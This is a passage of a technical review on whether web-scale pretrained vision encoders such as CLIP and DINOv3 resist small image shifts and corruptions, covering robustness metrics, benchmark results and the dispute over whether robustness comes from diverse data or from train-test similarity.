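# Whether web-scale pretrained vision models still fail under small shifts and corruptions

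## The models, the image changes and the measures of failure

Web-scale pretrained vision models are neural networks that learn from hundreds of millions or billions of internet images before anyone chooses a task for them. Developers reuse them to label photographs, search image collections, outline objects, or process images for chatbots and robots. Earlier models learned from about a million labelled photographs, and they often changed their label for a picture when someone moved it by one pixel, turned it slightly or blurred it, although a person would barely notice the difference. Whether the newer models still do this matters wherever a camera shakes, tilts or gets dirty. The answer depends quite heavily on how the image is altered and what counts as a failure, so both need defining before any results.

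The early evidence concerned convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image and so should, in principle, respond to an object in the same way wherever it lies. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six such networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of object. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed up to about 30% of the time. This setup probably exaggerates the problem, because few training images look like that. When they instead moved an ordinary cropping window by one pixel, the label changed roughly 5% to 14% of the time. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated ImageNet pictures by up to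 30 degrees and moved them by up to 24 pixels. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76% to 63% when they picked the change at random, and to 31% when they picked the worst one for each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, rescaled pictures in tiny steps and found that the smaller ResNet-18 changed its top label from one step to the next 15.6% of the time. After adjusting for improved accuracy on clean images, they also found that networks had barely become more robust to noise, blur and bad weather since AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom in vision.

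### How the newer models learn

Each newer model is built around an encoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a vector called an embedding. The two main training methods use different objectives.

A contrastive image-text model has one encoder for images and another for text. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. The encoders turn them into image vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and text vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, all rescaled to length 1, so that the dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. That gives a table of $N^2$ similarities, of which only the $N$ on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For each image, a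 softmax converts its row into probabilities over all the captions in the batch:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_k / \tau)}$$

The loss combines the average of $-\log p(i \mid i)$ with a corresponding term computed from captions to images. Training adjusts both encoders and the temperature $\tau$ to reduce this loss, which brings each image closer to its own caption and moves it away from the others.

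Radford and colleagues altered the training images only by taking a random square crop. Each caption was therefore paired with different crops of its photograph over the 32 passes through the data, which somewhat encourages the encoder to ignore position. It does so only indirectly, because the loss never compares two crops of the same image. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes contrastive training on image-text pairs as the dominant recipe for reusable visual representations. One common variant replaces the softmax over the batch with a sigmoid, which scores each pair separately as matched or mismatched.

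A self-supervised backbone learns from images alone. In the method that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used at Meta, two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same photograph. Each copy ends in a small extra network, the head, which converts the embedding into scores over a long list of learned prototypes. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and the student's weights change so as to reduce

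$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum p_t \log p_s .$$

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A further loss trains the student to match the teacher's output for image regions hidden from the student, and another term spreads the embeddings in a batch apart to discourage the model from giving every image the same vector. Oquab and colleagues trained on 142 million images, chosen from a pool of 1.2 billion for their similarity to curated collections such as ImageNet. Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), raised the main curated set to 1.689 billion images, drawn from about 17 billion on Instagram, and the network to 6.7 billion parameters. Every training image supplied two large crops and eight small ones.

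In principle, this training addresses the shift problem directly, because two random crops of a photograph differ by far more than one pixel and the loss penalises disagreement between them. But the penalty is an average over random crops, so it guarantees nothing about any one image. It also applies to the head's scores, whereas developers usually discard the head and reuse the embedding underneath, which can keep information about position that the head removed.

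Zero-shot classification turns a contrastive model's embeddings into labels. Each class name is put into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder embeds the sentence, and the image gets the class whose text embedding is closest to its own. Without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50. Accuracy depends on the wording of the sentences, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added 3.5 points over a single phrasing.

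This training gives DINOv2 and DINOv3 no text encoder, so they are usually tested with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to predict labels from the frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled images. Developers can fit a text encoder afterwards, which makes zero-shot use possible. *Clipstral* (2026) notes that dino.txt did this for DINOv2, and Siméoni and colleagues applied the same method to their own DINOv3. Radford and colleagues point out that a zero-shot classifier is also linear, but its weights come from sentences instead of labelled examples. On most of the datasets they tried, it scored 10 to 25 points below a linear probe. A label changes when an embedding crosses a boundary, and the encoder determines how far the embedding moves while the classifier determines where the boundary lies. If zero-shot CLIP changes its label more often than DINOv2 with a probe, the cause may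 therefore be either the encoder or the classifier.

Nearly all of these encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a $224 \times 224$ image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. It maps each patch to a vector, adds a vector for the patch's position, and processes the resulting sequence much as a language model processes words.

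### The changes to the image

"Shifting an image by one pixel" can mean several things, and some disagreements in this literature arise because experimenters chose different meanings. A crop shift imitates a very slight turn of the camera. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resize a photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and cut a 224 × 224 window out of it. Moving the window one pixel to the right removes the leftmost column of pixels, adds a new column on the right, and shifts everything else one pixel to the left. They used only photographs in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every crop they tested, so a missing object can't explain a change in the predicted label.

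In a circular shift, columns that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, which does not happen in a real camera. Circular shifts are mathematically convenient because no pixels are lost or added, so a designer can build a network whose output provably never changes under whole-pixel circular shifts. Such a proof does not carry over to crop shifts, where new content enters the frame. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) also tests half-pixel shifts, produced by interpolation, which is sensible because objects in front of a real camera need not move by whole pixels.

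For rotations, Engstrom and colleagues move the pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $(\delta u, \delta v)$ the translation. The new positions mostly fall between pixels, so the software has to interpolate, which softens the picture a little. A rotation test is thus also a very mild blur test. Rotation leaves empty corners too, which they filled with black. To check that lost content was not the cause of the errors, they put the images on a black canvas large enough to keep everything in view and trained a network on images padded in that way. Its accuracy at the worst setting was lower still, at 15%. Their limit of 30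 degrees is generous for something one might call small, and any figure for rotation needs its range of angles beside it.

Corruptions degrade the image without moving it much. The standard test is ImageNet-C, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
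- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, from barely visible to severe, for 75 versions in all. A computer program generates all of them, even weather effects such as snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight JPEG damage. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colour) for tuning. That rule is simple to follow when the training set is ImageNet but much harder to apply to a billion web images, many of which are already blurred, foggy or heavily compressed.

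Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and usually given as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

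Part of that improvement comes from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images. Relative mCE measures only the deterioration, by subtracting each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images before comparing it with AlexNet. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. A falling mCE therefore means that classifiers make fewer errors on corrupted images, but it is weak evidence that corruption reduces their accuracy by less.

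### What counts as a failure

Studies of small shifts usually ask whether the output stays the same, regardless of whether it was right. Write $T(I, \Delta)$ for image $I$ after a shift $\Delta$ and $f$ for the model's output. Shifman and Weiss define consistency as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\big[\,f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\,\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. This is the probability that a randomly chosen allowed shift leaves the output of a randomly chosen image alone. Worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness, takes the least favourable shift for each image:

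$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\,\min_{\Delta}\; f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\,\big].$$

Under worst-case robustness, an image counts as stable only if the model's output stays the same under every allowed shift. Consistency instead averages over those shifts. Each image's minimum over the shifts cannot exceed its average, and this remains true after averaging over images, so worst-case robustness cannot exceed consistency.

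Consistency can be much higher than worst-case robustness. Suppose there are 100 images and eight allowed shifts, and that ten of the images change label under exactly one shift each. Ten of the 800 shifted images then have a new label, so consistency is 98.75%, but worst-case robustness is only 90%. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 on 1,000 ImageNet images with one-pixel crop shifts and found a consistency of 97.60% and a worst-case robustness of 93.45%. Consistency is closer to the reliability of a single snapshot, while worst-case robustness matters more for a video camera that jitters through many positions, since it will sooner or later reach any position that changes the label.

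Worst-case figures also depend on how thorough the search is, because a search that skips some of the allowed changes can overstate a model's robustness but never understate it. Engstrom and colleagues searched for damaging rotations and translations of the same ImageNet pictures in three ways, and measured accuracy under the worst change found rather than whether the output stayed the same. ResNet-50's accuracy was 63% when they followed the gradient of the network's loss, the standard technique for attacks on individual pixels. It was 48% when they tried ten random changes per image, and 31% when they tried a full grid of 5 × 5 translations and 31 angles.

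The output $f$ can be something other than a label. Because developers reuse embeddings for many tasks, Shifman and Weiss also use an image's embedding to find its nearest neighbour among 1,300 other images of the same class, and check whether a shift changes which image is nearest. This test is severe because a tiny movement of the embedding will swap two nearly tied candidates, and for many purposes the swap would do no harm.

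ImageNet-C, by contrast, reports errors, and a loss of accuracy differs from a rate of changed labels. In an invented example, a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly before a slight blur and 79 after it. Accuracy falls by 1 point, but 9 labels change. The table sorts the images into the five categories that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*.

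| Before blur | After blur | Category | Images | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | retained correctness | 76 | no |
| right | wrong | harmful flip | 4 | yes |
| wrong | right | correction | 3 | yes |
| wrong | a different wrong label | changed error | 2 | yes |
| wrong | the same wrong label | persistent error | 15 | no |

The drop in accuracy equals harmful flips minus corrections, 4 − 3 = 1. The flip rate adds harmful flips, corrections and changes from one wrong label to another, 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed labels, because corrections offset harmful flips and changes between wrong labels have no effect. If 80 of 100 images are right before and 79 are right after, anywhere from 1 to 41 labels could have changed.

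The three totals (80 right before, 79 right after, 9 changed) don't determine the number of harmful flips. It could be as low as 1, with no corrections and 8 changed errors, or as high as 5, with 4 corrections and no changed errors. Finding the exact number requires a record of the prediction for each image before and after the change.

A benchmark that reports only accuracy can't show how often a model's answers change, which is its flip rate. A model that loses one point of accuracy under blur may be changing its answer on 1% of images or on 40%. But a low flip rate alone doesn't make a model good, since a program that answered "dog" to every picture would score 100% on both consistency and worst-case robustness.

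## The case that large and varied pretraining brings robustness

Supporters of web-scale pretraining expect it to remove most of these failures without anyone working on them one by one. If nearly every training photograph of a banana shows a ripe yellow one, in focus and in the middle of the frame, a network can learn to label bananas partly by colour, sharpness and position, and still score well on test photographs from the same source. Web images also include green bananas, drawings of bananas, and bananas at the edge of badly lit phone pictures. Position then predicts the caption poorly, so the model learns to give it less weight and to rely on cues that nearly all pictures of bananas share. By this argument, a model that has seen enough varied images learns which changes do not matter, including changes no engineer would have thought to simulate.

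Siméoni and colleagues hold a version of this view for self-supervised backbones. They list robustness to input shifts among the benefits of training on images alone, and they expect pretraining on diverse images to help across many domains and tasks. If the argument is right, a model with more varied training should do better on unfamiliar pictures than an equally accurate model with less varied training, whatever the architecture. The comparison has to match the models on accuracy because a better classifier tends to do better on almost any test set.

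### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed a way to account for standard accuracy when measuring robustness. They imagine one model that falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To decide which is more robust, they compare each model's accuracy on the shifted images with the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

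They answer this by fitting a line through the results of many ordinary models, meaning models trained only on the usual ImageNet training set with no special measures for robustness. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they first convert each accuracy $p$ to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. On this scale the results lie close to a straight line with some slope $a$ and intercept $b$, which gives a baseline $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$:

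$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$$

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ beats that baseline, after converting back to ordinary percentages:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

As an invented example, let $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the odds of a right answer halve on the shifted test set. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%. If the model reaches 75%, its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. A model with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If this model reaches 80%, its effective robustness is −1.8 points, even though it labels more of the shifted images correctly than the first model.

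On this invented line, ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy lose 13.3 points, and those with 90% lose 8.2. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because higher standard accuracy alone can produce it.

### What helped ImageNet models in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They focused mainly on natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified pictures collected in a different way. To build ImageNetV2, for example, a team repeated the collection of ImageNet's test set as closely as it could, while ObjectNet shows everyday objects in widely varied scenes.

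Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on these sets closely. The line explained practically all of the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2$ = 0.95). Newer architectures raised both accuracies but seldom moved models off the line. Training methods designed to resist noise, blur or deliberate attacks did little to improve robustness to natural shifts, and effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (*r* = 0.24).

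Only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. NoisyStudent, which used 300 million images from a Google collection, reached 1.1, because its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection scored −0.23, showing no improvement despite three hundred times the usual amount of data. The largest benefit, 29.1 points, came on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which ordinary ImageNet training lacks.

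Taori and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of quantity. They trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second of the images in each class, and found that accuracy fell while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. This fits the view that variety matters more than the number of images, because a random half of ImageNet has much the same mix of pictures as the whole. They also saw no change in effective robustness when they cut the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125, which fits that view less well because having fewer classes presumably reduces variety. They caution that all these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data may help only above that size.

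### CLIP's result in 2021

Nearly all the models of 2020 had trained on ImageNet at some stage. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP zero-shot, without ImageNet training, on seven natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. An ordinary ResNet-101 made about five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet itself. The best zero-shot CLIP model matched the ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet but did far better on the other sets. Across the CLIP models, zero-shot classification shrank the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

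Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Almost all of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness disappeared, leaving it level with the best earlier ImageNet models.

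The probe raised CLIP's standard accuracy without making it much worse at recognising drawings or oddly placed objects. Its effective robustness fell because the baseline predicts higher shifted accuracy for a model with higher standard accuracy, and CLIP's shifted accuracy had not risen to match. A large $\rho$ can thus come partly from a modest score on the standard test. The result also means that pretraining data alone cannot determine effective robustness, since the two versions of CLIP shared an encoder and differed only in the classifier. Radford and colleagues left open whether the training data, the captions or the absence of ImageNet training had produced the zero-shot gains, and researchers have since disputed how far similarity between the web images and the test images explains them.

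### DINOv3 and its rivals

More recent encoders do well even with a probe trained on ImageNet, the setting in which CLIP lost most of its advantage. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues trained such probes on many frozen encoders, adjusting image sizes so that the main web-trained encoders each received 1,024 patches. They compared DINOv3 with DINOv2 and two contrastive image-text models, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. The table also includes Web-DINO, a self-supervised model with seven billion parameters trained on uncurated images, and EVA-CLIP, a contrastive model with 18 billion parameters. The last column is an error score, so lower is better.

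| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 33.0 |

DINOv3 gained only 1.1 points over DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 12.6 on ObjectNet, 10.0 on ImageNet-R and 5.9 on Sketch. If varied pretraining brings robustness, we would expect large gains on unfamiliar images and little change on familiar ones. DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also scored within two points of one another on each of these three unfamiliar sets, although DINOv3, unlike the other two, learned without captions. This makes it less likely that captions are essential to this kind of robustness.

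On ImageNet-C, however, the same three encoders are far apart, with errors from 19.6 to 30.0. SigLIP 2 makes more errors there than DINOv2, despite its far larger training set. EVA-CLIP, the largest encoder in the table, has the highest error. Despite its size, Web-DINO does worse than DINOv2 on every test shown except ObjectNet, where it does better. Something besides scale must matter for corruptions, and a good score on drawings doesn't show that a model also copes with blur and noise.

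Siméoni and colleagues fitted no baseline for these classification tests, but they did report effective robustness for object detection, which requires a model to draw boxes around objects and name them. A detector built on frozen DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, the standard benchmark, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Its effective robustness was 36.8, against 34.3 to 34.7 for three competing detectors. Effective robustness is comparable only between models measured against the same baseline, so these values can't be compared with the one or two points that ImageNet models gained on ImageNetV2. The detection baseline is much lower. Subtracting effective robustness from the COCO-O scores leaves about 45% of each detector's COCO score.

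The improvement from DINOv2 to DINOv3 also has several possible causes. The training set grew about twelvefold, but the developers enlarged the network too, and changed the training schedule, the position encoding and part of the loss. They then trained smaller models to imitate DINOv3, a process called distillation, and these models help a little to separate the causes.

One of these smaller models is a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The developers compared its large version with a standard ConvNeXt-Large trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes. On a version of ImageNet with cleaner labels, the distilled network scored 88.9% and the standard one 89.6%. On ImageNet-R, the distilled network scored 81.3% and the standard one 58.4%. The gap was smaller on ObjectNet (59.3% against 55.0%). The architecture was the same, so the gain must have come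 from training. It's hard to say how much came from the teacher's images and how much from the teacher's method.

Vision transformers of different sizes also learned from the same teacher. The smallest, with 21 million parameters, reached 87.0% on ImageNet with the cleaner labels and 50.9% on ObjectNet. One with 840 million parameters reached 90.3% and 78.6%. The small network was only 3.3 points behind on ImageNet's familiar images but 27.7 points behind on ObjectNet's unfamiliar ones. Learning from DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion images, therefore does not guarantee that a small student will be as robust as a large one.

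This matters for the newest encoders, several of which learn by distillation. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes an encoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM3, a model that outlines objects. It rivals DINOv3 on tasks such as segmentation with a fraction of the parameters. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), Zhu, Suri and colleagues distilled several specialised encoders into one large teacher, then distilled that teacher into encoders small enough for phones and other devices. These models get much of the benefit of web-scale data through their teachers. An earlier RADIO model, which Siméoni and colleagues included in their tests, did slightly better than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, Sketch and ObjectNet but slightly worse on ImageNet-C, even though DINOv2 was one of its teachers.

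### Sensitivity to very small shifts

A one-pixel shift is a very different test from drawings and unusual scenes. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested whether scale also helps with very small movements. A function is equivariant to shifts if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount and changes nothing else. A classifier outputs a list of class scores, which have no position in the image, so equivariance here means that the scores stay the same when the image shifts.

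The Lie derivative measures how fast they change as the image begins to move. Let $T_t x$ be image $x$ shifted by $t$ pixels, where $t$ can be a small fraction. For a classifier $f$, the Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{f(T_t x) - f(x)}{t}$$

It has one entry for each class. For a layer inside the network whose output is itself a kind of image, one first moves the shifted output back by $t$ and then takes the difference. To get a single number for a model, Gruver and colleagues square the entries, average them over the $d$ classes, and average again over images:

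$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x) \rVert^2}{d}\right]$$

They call this the local equivariance error. A model whose scores never respond to a shift has an error of zero.

They applied the measure to 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixers, which combine information across patches with fully connected layers. The more accurate a classifier was on ImageNet, the less its scores changed under a tiny shift. Among models of similar accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and the others, even though convolution was designed to handle shifts. Rotation and shearing gave the same pattern, as did other measures that moved images by up to ten pixels.

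Gruver and colleagues also found that larger vision transformers had lower errors than smaller ones of the same family, and that a network trained on more data had a lower error than the same network trained on less. These differences were larger than the improvement from a filter that engineers had added to ResNet-50 to reduce this error. Better training recipes also reduced the error of a ResNeXt-50, even though some of their main techniques, such as blending two training images, have no obvious connection with shifts.

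This is probably the most relevant evidence on small movements for the view that scale brings robustness, because the models improved without anyone building equivariance into them. But most of it is a correlation across models that differ in many ways. The benefit also weakened away from the training data. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed similar gaps. A model that has learned to ignore shifts in everyday photographs may therefore be more sensitive to them in microscope images.

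A low average sensitivity also does not determine how many labels change. Suppose a model scores a picture 2.0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "wolf", and each pixel of shift to the right changes these scores by −0.3 and +0.1. If the rates stay constant, a half-pixel shift flips the label, since "dog" falls to 1.85 and "wolf" rises to 1.95. Another picture with the same rates but starting scores of 8.0 and 1.0 keeps its label after the same shift, even though both pictures contribute equally to the local equivariance error.

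### Average accuracy and individual images

Effective robustness has a similar limitation, because it compares average accuracies. ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch contain different pictures from the standard test set, so there are no original and altered versions of an image between which to count flips. When a shifted test set does consist of altered copies, corrections still offset harmful flips in the average, so one cannot tell from $\rho$ how many predicted labels changed.

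Taori and colleagues came closest to measuring flips, using two sets of video clips. They took a central frame from each clip and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person. They measured standard accuracy on the central frames and shifted accuracy on the frame in each group on which the classifier did worst, so a single wrong neighbour made the whole group count as an error.

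Networks trained to resist deliberate attacks on individual pixels did well on effective robustness, averaging 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on the other. But their standard accuracy was low, which lowered the baseline for their shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with a protective measure minus that of the same model without it. For ResNet-50s trained against attacks, this averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so on average they made more errors on the worst frames than they would have with ordinary training.

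More training data did not reliably help with these clips. Among the models with extra data, only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness, at 2.4 and 7.4 points. It had also trained on labels generated by an earlier model, so the extra images may not fully explain its result. An effective robustness of zero means only that a model does as well as the baseline predicts. Models on that baseline still classify many central frames correctly but get a nearly identical neighbouring frame wrong.

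## The case that the gains come from having seen similar images

A simpler explanation for these gains is that the models' web training data already included pictures much like the test pictures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich blurred ImageNet photographs in 2019, blur was largely new to the classifiers they tested. A web crawl contains many damaged pictures, along with sketches, cartoons and paintings. A model trained on such a crawl may do well on the old tests because its training data included the same kinds of image. If so, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle distortions absent from that data.

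Web-scale training data contains images similar to those in robustness benchmarks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings in the 400-million-image version of LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in LAION to as much as 69% on sketches with a copy there.

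That correlation doesn't prove that exposure caused the gains, because objects that people draw often may also be easy to recognise. Exposure also isn't a flaw in itself, since having seen blur should help a model that will be used with a slightly blurry camera. The two explanations make different predictions about images unlike any in the training data, and separating them requires experiments that change the training data.

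### Captions, quantity and the source of the images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained ResNet-50 encoders on these photographs, either with the captions and CLIP's contrastive loss or with ordinary class labels. On a plot of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

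The reverse experiment removed most of the language from YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that does make CLIP robust. An encoder trained on the pictures alone was fine-tuned as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. Captions therefore seem to help mainly by making it possible to train on varied images without labelling them by hand.

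The evidence did not support the other possible explanations either. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with the wording of the class descriptions, and any increase in effective robustness came entirely from lower standard accuracy. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size based on earlier work, including Taori and colleagues' finding that training on random subsets of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged.

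Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments show that the choice of training images matters, but they only compare one collection with another. A collection can help either because it is more varied or because it has more images like those in the test.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) widened the comparison to six sources, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each: YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and Google's Conceptual Captions. No source was best on every test. CLIP models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was the same for all six sources.

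Variety in the training data does not seem to be enough to make a model robust, since mixing two sources produced less robustness than using the better one alone. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and its effective robustness was between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source. It stayed in between when they used all 30 million pairs. As they changed the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

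They also give a simplified mathematical model that behaves this way. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each training image is a vector $y\,w$ plus random noise, so that the direction $w$ separates the classes. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the corresponding directions in the standard and shifted test sets, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise there. A linear classifier trained on these images learns a noisy estimate of $w$. With $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, its two accuracies satisfy

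$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}})} \approx \frac{s_2\cos(w_2, w)}{s_1\cos(w_1, w)}$$

when there are many dimensions and many training examples. The number of examples affects both accuracies but cancels from the ratio.

As an invented example, let $s_1 = s_2$ and let the cosines be 0.8 for the standard test and 0.4 for the shifted one, a ratio of 0.5. A classifier with 84.1% standard accuracy then gets 69.1% on the shifted set. Doubling the data from the same source raises these to 92.1% and 76.0% but leaves the ratio unchanged. Switching instead to a source whose cosine with the shifted set is 0.6 raises shifted accuracy to 77.3% and leaves standard accuracy at 84.1%. For a mixture, $w$ is a weighted average of the two sources' directions, so the ratio falls between theirs. Real images are more complicated than one direction plus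 noise, but in this model more data from the same source does not improve robustness, and a new source improves it only if its direction is closer to that of the shifted test set.

### A second reference test

A modest score on the standard test set can inflate effective robustness, so the choice of that test set matters. ImageNet's test images resemble its training images, so a CLIP model trained on other data is at a disadvantage on them, which lowers its baseline.

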